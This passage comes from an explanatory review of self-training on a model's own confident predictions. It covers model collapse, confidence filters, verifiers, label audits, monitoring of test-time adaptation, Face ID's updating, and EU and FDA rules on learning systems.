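The original model had an AUROC of 0.711 and was right on 86.7% of the answers in its most confident fifth. Truncated cross-entropy prevented overconfidence, but its effect on AUROC was too small to distinguish from chance. Focal loss improved the ranking but made the model strongly underconfident. Focal loss followed by entropy matching kept the better ranking and gave a calibration error of 0.094, close to the standard loop's. With three seeds, Sumit and colleagues could not rule out that focal loss helped mainly because the model trained less on its own answers.

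### Whether filtering by confidence prevents collapse

Sumit and colleagues also tested a confidence filter. In each round, they kept the half of the answers in which the model was more confident and trained on them twice. The natural comparison is the random half in the earlier table, which used the same number of answers and steps. After five rounds, the model trained with the filter was overconfident by 0.046, while the models trained on random halves were underconfident by 0.003 on average. Entropy also fell faster with the filter. Accuracy and AUROC were about the same, so the filter raised confidence without improving the answers.

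This result comes from one run with one rule. The control's result had a standard deviation of 0.021 over three seeds, so a gap of 0.049 is suggestive but could be partly due to chance. The gap is in the direction that the earlier gradient calculation predicts for filtered answers.

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that recursive training makes errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. They also prove that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence, even if all the training data are synthetic. Qiao and colleagues, however, prove that selection can speed up collapse. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) let code-writing models select their own training data and found that the selection stopped working.

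The four studies differ in who scores the data and in what counts as failure:

| Study | What scores the data | Does the scorer change? | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The original model, comparing several answers per question | No | Growth of error |
| Qiao and colleagues | A small, unrepresentative set of real data | No | Variety of outputs |
| Song and colleagues | The current model | Yes | Correctness of programs |
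| Sumit and colleagues | The current model, with one answer per question | Yes | Confidence compared with accuracy |

Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital or bank that generates synthetic records and keeps those most similar to its few real ones. Their theorem describes a bell curve fitted to all the data so far, where each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target. The curve's mean moves to the target and its variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool.

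Suppose the target is the centre of the bell curve and the program keeps the closest quarter of its samples. If each sample is a single number, the kept samples have about 3% of the curve's variance. The samples added in round t make up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so they multiply its variance by about 1 − 0.97/(t + 1). After ten rounds, a tenth of the original variance remains, whereas almost all of it would remain if the program added random samples. The samples closest to the centre are also the most probable, so a confidence filter would make the same selection. Accumulating data therefore does not protect variety if a filter removes most of the variety from the samples added each round.

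The experiments support this less consistently than the theorem does. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators for ten rounds, each time choosing a quarter of the generated images by comparing them with an unrepresentative reference set. On CIFAR-10, recall, a measure of variety, was 0.35 to 0.47 with three standard selection methods and 0.48 with random selection. On a set of faces, it was 0.46 to 0.51 with the same methods and 0.28 with random selection, so biased selection can still be better than random selection. Recall was higher still, at least 0.57 on both datasets, when the references combined information from several institutions.

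This result is consistent with the proof by Fu and colleagues. A filter that removes variety may be removing mistakes when each question has one right answer, but it removes the rare patients when the aim is to generate realistic medical records. A model can also become overconfident while keeping its accuracy, as in the loop of Sumit and colleagues, and a bound on error would not reveal this.

A fixed scorer matters for another reason. Song and colleagues write the distribution of accepted programs as

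q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z

where p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, r(c) is the chance that the review accepts it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and the review accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the others. Then 75% of the accepted programs are correct. If the reviewer drifts until it accepts 95% of both kinds, only 50% are, and training is the same as with no review.

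In each round of one experiment, SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, generated a pool of programs, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. When SantaCoder itself judged whether each program was acceptable, its acceptance scores rose while its results on programming tests fell. An operator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the code was improving. Every version of the loop left the model worse than it started, including those with fixed outside checks such as whether the code compiled, so a fixed scorer did not prevent the decline.

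The scorer in the proof by Fu and colleagues stays fixed, but a deployed model that updates on its own confident predictions usually scores them with its latest parameters. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses that case, using the current model's log-probability for a response as the reward in every round. One round can fail if the original model spreads probability too thinly, as it does on long answers. If each of 32 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of at most 3.4%. Over many rounds, the effect of this poor start fades exponentially, provided that the model's most probable response never falls below a minimum probability and stays clearly more probable than any other.

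Success in this theory means that the model concentrates its probability on the response it was already most likely to give. A round succeeds on a question if the model gives that response more than half the time, and fails otherwise. The definition does not depend on the true answer, so a round can succeed on a question even when the response is wrong.

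## Checks from outside the model, and what deployed systems use

An update that strengthens a wrong answer produces the same rise in confidence as one that strengthens a right answer. To tell them apart, an operator needs information from outside the model, such as a person's label, the result of running a program, or another model's judgment.

Even a few true labels limit how far confidence can rise. In the earlier two-class calculation, pseudo-labels push a prediction by 1 − p and true labels push it by a − p on average, where p is the confidence and a is the precision of the accepted predictions. If people label a random share q of the accepted images and pseudo-labels cover the rest, the average push is

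(1 − q)(1 − p) + q(a − p) = 1 − p − q(1 − a)

Training stops changing the model's confidence p when p = 1 − q(1 − a), where q is the share of images with true labels and a is the precision. At a precision of 0.90, confidence keeps rising towards 1 if there are no true labels, but settles at 0.99 if people label a tenth of the images and at 0.95 if they label half. Labelling a tenth also brings it to 0.95 if each true label counts nine times as much as a pseudo-label. A small number of true labels can therefore keep confidence from rising all the way to 1, but restoring calibration takes many more labels or much heavier weights.

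### Auditing accepted predictions

An operator can also use labels to check a model without training on them. The operator draws n predictions at random from those that passed the threshold, and people supply the correct answers. If their true error rate is e, the sample contains no mistakes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With n = 300, that probability is 5% when e is 0.99%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 predictions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%.

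The limit applies only to the group of predictions the operator sampled. Suppose trucks at night make up 0.5% of the camera's accepted images, the model mislabels 60% of them, and it gets everything else right. The overall error rate is 0.3%, and an audit of 300 images has a 41% chance of finding no errors. To support a 1% limit for trucks at night, the operator needs to audit 300 accepted images of such trucks.

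An audit's result also goes out of date as the model changes. On the image streams described earlier, ETA was most accurate after about 200 batches and collapsed later, so an audit at its peak would have missed the collapse.

### Setting the threshold from labelled data

Instead of testing a threshold after the fact, developers can use labelled data to choose it. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyse a procedure modelled on commercial labelling services:

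1. People label a random sample of a data pool for validation, and a separate sample for training.
2. The software trains a classifier and finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the error on the validation data, plus a safety margin, stays within a target.
3. It labels everything in the pool above that threshold and removes it from the pool.
4. People label some of the remaining uncertain examples, and the software trains a new classifier and repeats the process.

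The machine's labels never enter its own training set, so its mistakes cannot feed back. The cost is a large number of human labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues tried the procedure on Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, with a target error of 10% and up to 10,000 further labels for training:

| Validation labels | Share labelled by machine, no margin | Error | Share labelled by machine, with margin | Error |
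|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 6,000 | 17.3% | 14.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 43.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% | 9.0% |

Without the margin, the procedure missed its target even with 10,000 validation labels, probably because it searches many thresholds for the lowest one that seems acceptable, which favours thresholds that look good by luck. Easier tasks need far fewer labels. With 200 validation labels and no margin, the software labelled 83% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative, with an error of 4.8%, within its 5% target.

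The procedure can work even when the classifier is poor. In one artificial example, the two classes form concentric circles, so the best straight boundary is wrong half the time. The procedure still labelled nearly all the points with less than 1% error, because each new classifier was accurate in some region and the procedure used validation data to find that region. It needs high precision only above the threshold, and it measures that precision directly on labelled data.

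Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that keeping the excess error within about ε takes validation labels in each round in proportion to 1/ε². Cutting the allowed excess error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 100 times as many labels. The guarantee also requires validation data drawn at random from the pool that the machine labels. The camera has no fixed pool, so its operator would need new labels whenever conditions changed.

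### Buying labels during adaptation

A cheaper approach is to buy labels for a few chosen inputs as the stream arrives. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training*, use two models. A labelling model supplies the pseudo-labels and trains only on true labels. A working model makes the predictions that people use, and it trains on both kinds of label. The software requests a true label with probability

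σ / (σ + |H|)

where |H| measures how far the input lies from the labelling model's decision boundary, and σ sets how often the software asks. It requests a label half the time when |H| equals σ, and 1% of the time when |H| is 99σ.

On yearbook portraits, the method reached 93.7% accuracy with true labels for 3.8% of the images. A standard online method reached 94.0% with every label and 91.8% with 3.8% of the labels, spread evenly. A small number of well-chosen labels therefore gave most of the benefit of full labelling.

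The theory covers models with convex losses, such as linear classifiers. If some classifier separates the classes with a margin at every moment, the expected number of wrong pseudo-labels is at most

(2G²/σ²) · (γC + ε)

Here C is the total distance the best classifier moves over the stream, ε measures how far the labelling model starts from it, and G and γ are constants. The bound does not grow with the length of the stream unless the best classifier moves. If the classes overlap, however, the bound includes an additional loss at every step.

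The rule also gives some protection when the correct answer changes, as with the delivery vans, because the probability of requesting a label never reaches zero. If 1,000 vans use the road each day and the software requests labels for 1% of them, it receives ten corrections a day.

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) adds true labels to entropy minimization on large image networks. On ImageNet-C, with 15 types of image damage in sequence and without resets, Tent had an error of 70.9% and ETA 56.9%. The paper's method had an error of 53.3% with one true label per batch of 64 images, compared with 53.7% for an existing method that used three labels per batch.

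They also asked which batches should get a label. Their software gives priority to batches with an unusually large number of confident predictions, on the assumption that the model can then learn reliably from a correction. Within such a batch, it picks the image on which the model's prediction differs most from the prediction of a slowly moving average of the model. Labelling one image in every fifth batch, or one image in 320, reduced a ResNet-50's error on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes from 58.0% to 53.9%. Labelling an image from three batches in five worked almost as well as labelling one from every batch.

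These streams are much shorter than the ones on which most image methods collapsed, so the results don't show whether such sparse labels would prevent a late collapse. The benefit also depends on how quickly the labels arrive. Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods of this kind got much worse when labels were late, and a person checking the camera's images might take hours.

### Checking answers with tools

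For some tasks, software can do part of the checking. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to the majority vote that TTRL uses to create pseudo-labels. A second language model, the verifier, turns each of the 64 solutions into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the verifier finds that the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

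If the verifier approves half of the correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones, each correct solution counts on average as 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 votes and each wrong one as 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. A correct answer then beats a wrong one if it has more than two thirds as many solutions as the wrong one. The check can therefore overturn a wrong majority of 28 solutions to 20, but not one of 40 to 10.

The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model improved only from 73.0% to 74.6%. The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. On these puzzles, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

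Running the programs accounts for only part of the improvement. On AIME, a verifier that read the solutions but ran no code raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running code added the other 2.5 points. The verifier scored only 1.7% on the same test, so it probably did not pass on much mathematical knowledge. When the model checked its own solutions with the interpreter, accuracy was 16.7%.

The verifier's judgments were right only about 73% of the time, which explains why giving extra votes to solutions that passed the check worked better than discarding those that failed. With a very small verifier, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting. An interpreter can catch arithmetic errors, but if the solution sets up the problem wrongly and the program copies that set-up, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

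### What an imperfect checker does over many rounds

A checker's mistakes matter more when training continues. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a linear model that generates data, discards the examples a verifier rejects, and trains on the rest. The true parameters are θ*. The verifier accepts examples that are roughly consistent with its own estimate, θ_c. After k rounds, the model's parameters θₖ satisfy

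E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's estimate, wherever the truth lies. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the destination.

A model trained towards an inaccurate verifier can improve at first and then get worse. Suppose a single parameter starts 1.0 above its true value, the verifier's estimate is 0.5 below the true value, and each round moves the parameter a fifth of the remaining way to that estimate. After five rounds, the parameter is within 0.01 of the true value. After 20, it is 0.48 below. A developer who stopped at round five would report a great success, even though further rounds would give the model nearly all of the verifier's error.

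Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then trained it on its own output for 40 rounds. A verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the output for each digit, which added information from the 60,000 real digits used to train the verifier. On a distance measure where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real digits. The generator degraded severely without a verifier, and with verifiers trained on fewer real images it stopped improving early or got worse.

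In a test on news summaries, filtering again brought early gains that levelled off. But the filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the experiment provides little evidence about imperfect text checkers.

These results show a limitation of the frozen teachers and frozen copies described in earlier sections. A fixed reference stops errors from compounding, but a model that learns from it for long enough picks up its mistakes, including any that a distribution shift has caused. A verifier therefore needs to stay accurate under the same shift, so one that checks the camera's predictions must also work in fog.

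### Monitoring without new labels

An operator who cannot get labels can still watch for signs of failure. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a model's average error on the stream exceeds the source model's original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The monitor uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of any false alarm stays below a chosen limit (20% in the paper's experiments) however long the stream runs. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every batch, would eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

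Their estimate of the error starts from an identity. If a cutoff divides predictions into certain and uncertain ones, then

error = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share certain but wrong

On an unlabelled stream, we can measure how many predictions are uncertain, but not how many are wrong. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average, the share of predictions that are uncertain but correct rises from the source data to the stream by no more than the share of stream predictions that are certain but wrong. Under this assumption, the error rate on the stream is at least the share of its predictions that are uncertain minus the share that were uncertain but correct on the source data. If 40% of predictions on the stream are uncertain, and 8% on the source data were uncertain but correct, at least 32% of the stream's predictions are wrong.

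Adaptation makes a model more confident, so a fixed confidence cutoff would soon miss most errors. After each update, the software runs the new model on 1,000 labelled source examples and resets the cutoff to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The method needs access to old labelled data and confidence scores that still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the scores don't have to be calibrated.

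In tests with four adaptation methods, the alarm went off within 25 steps under severe noise and did not go off on undamaged images. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by raising Tent's learning rate. A collapsed model is highly confident, but this one presumably also failed on the labelled source examples, which moved the cutoff until most of its predictions counted as uncertain.

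The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. No alarm would sound for the delivery vans, for example, because the model's wrong labels for them are all confident. If fog makes the model unsure of many correct answers, the assumption can fail and the alarm can be false. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption held in nearly all of their tests, but checking it requires labels from the stream.

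The monitor also detects a late collapse slowly because it tracks a running average. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 90% after 9,000 images, and the alarm is set to go off when the average has risen five points, the monitor would need about 690 more images even if it counted every mistake correctly. If the jump came after 90,000 images, it would need about 6,900.

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers, using a cutoff fitted so that the set includes the correct answer at a chosen rate, like the 90% cutoffs of Shihab and colleagues. The standard guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the new questions come from the same distribution. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) addresses language models that keep training on new subjects while the mix of questions changes.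 The method estimates the current mix by clustering the questions, then reweights or resamples the labelled examples to match it. If half of the labelled examples are medical and half legal, but 90% of current questions are legal, each legal example gets a weight of 1.8 and each medical one 0.2.

The model can also decline to answer instead of returning a list of possibilities too long to be useful. Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of known subjects, but it cannot supply labelled examples for a subject that has none.

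### An inspection system in two factories

Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *Trimming the Risk*, measured how a confidence filter behaved when data from real production lines changed. One classifier looked for faulty printing on popsicle sticks, and another looked for defects in glass bottles. The researchers calibrated each model with a temperature and chose the lowest threshold at which it reached an F1 score of 95% on validation data. They then applied the filter to images from periods when the models were doing badly:

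| Product and data | Share passing the filter | Wrong labels that passed, as a share of all images | Precision above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, validation | 90.8% | 3.3% | 96% |
| Sticks, production | 82.3% | 16.6% | 80% |
| Bottles, validation | 95.7% | 3.8% | 96% |
| Bottles, production | 96.0% | 30.5% | 68% |

For bottles, the share of images passing the filter hardly changed, but the share of wrong labels among those images rose from 4% to 32%. The calibration on the original data did not hold for the new images. Experts traced the problem to new lighting and a kind of defect missing from the training images. On the other line, a damaged ink dispenser had started to smudge the prints.

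Abbassi and colleagues added a second filter that rejects images too unlike the original training data. It uses the training images as an outside reference but needs no new labels. With both filters, about 85% of the accepted labels were right for each product. However, the second filter discarded many correct labels, and only 37% of the bottle images passed.

They then updated each model once, either on all of its own labels or only on those that passed both filters. F1 scores were:

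| Training data | Sticks, validation | Sticks, production | Bottles, validation | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| All self-generated labels | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Labels passing both filters | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered self-training made the bottle model worse on old and new images alike, and filtering turned that loss into a small gain. The stick model improved on production images but lost 5.2 points on the original validation data, although Abbassi and colleagues write in their abstract that the gains came without such a loss. They did not test an update with the confidence filter alone, so the results don't show how much each of the two filters contributed. Each update was a single offline step on a few hundred images, which is much safer than a live loop. The researchers acknowledge that repeated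 updates would not teach the model new kinds of defect. For the damaged printer, they recommend alerting the maintenance team.

### Face ID

Face ID, the widely used system that unlocks Apple's phones, updates itself on confident predictions. It compares each new scan with stored mathematical representations of the owner's face. Apple says that after a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. Nobody confirms that the match was correct, so the system's own decision serves as the label.

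Two features limit the risk. A wrongly accepted face eventually drops out of the stored data. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) lists the representations from the original enrolment separately from those added later, so the owner's confirmed face remains available as a reference. The task is also narrower than the camera's, because the system recognizes only one person and changes its stored examples of that person.

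Face ID treats a near miss differently. AppleInsider describes this as a close match that forces the user to enter a passcode. According to Apple's guide, if the failed match is above a certain quality threshold and the user enters the passcode immediately afterward, Face ID captures the face again and adds the result to its stored data.

The passcode provides information that the face scan cannot. It also lets the system learn from scans it was unsure about, such as a face with a new beard, where a label is most useful. But entering the passcode proves only that the user knows it. A sibling with a similar face and the right code could, in principle, add their own face to the stored data.

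### Legal rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to put suitable safeguards in place. The article does not prescribe a method, so it does not ban self-training or make a confidence threshold sufficient for compliance.

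The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers seek advance approval for changes to AI software through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. A maker who wanted a device to train on its own confident predictions would have to specify in advance how to test the updated model, and a rise in the model's confidence would be weak evidence that it still worked.
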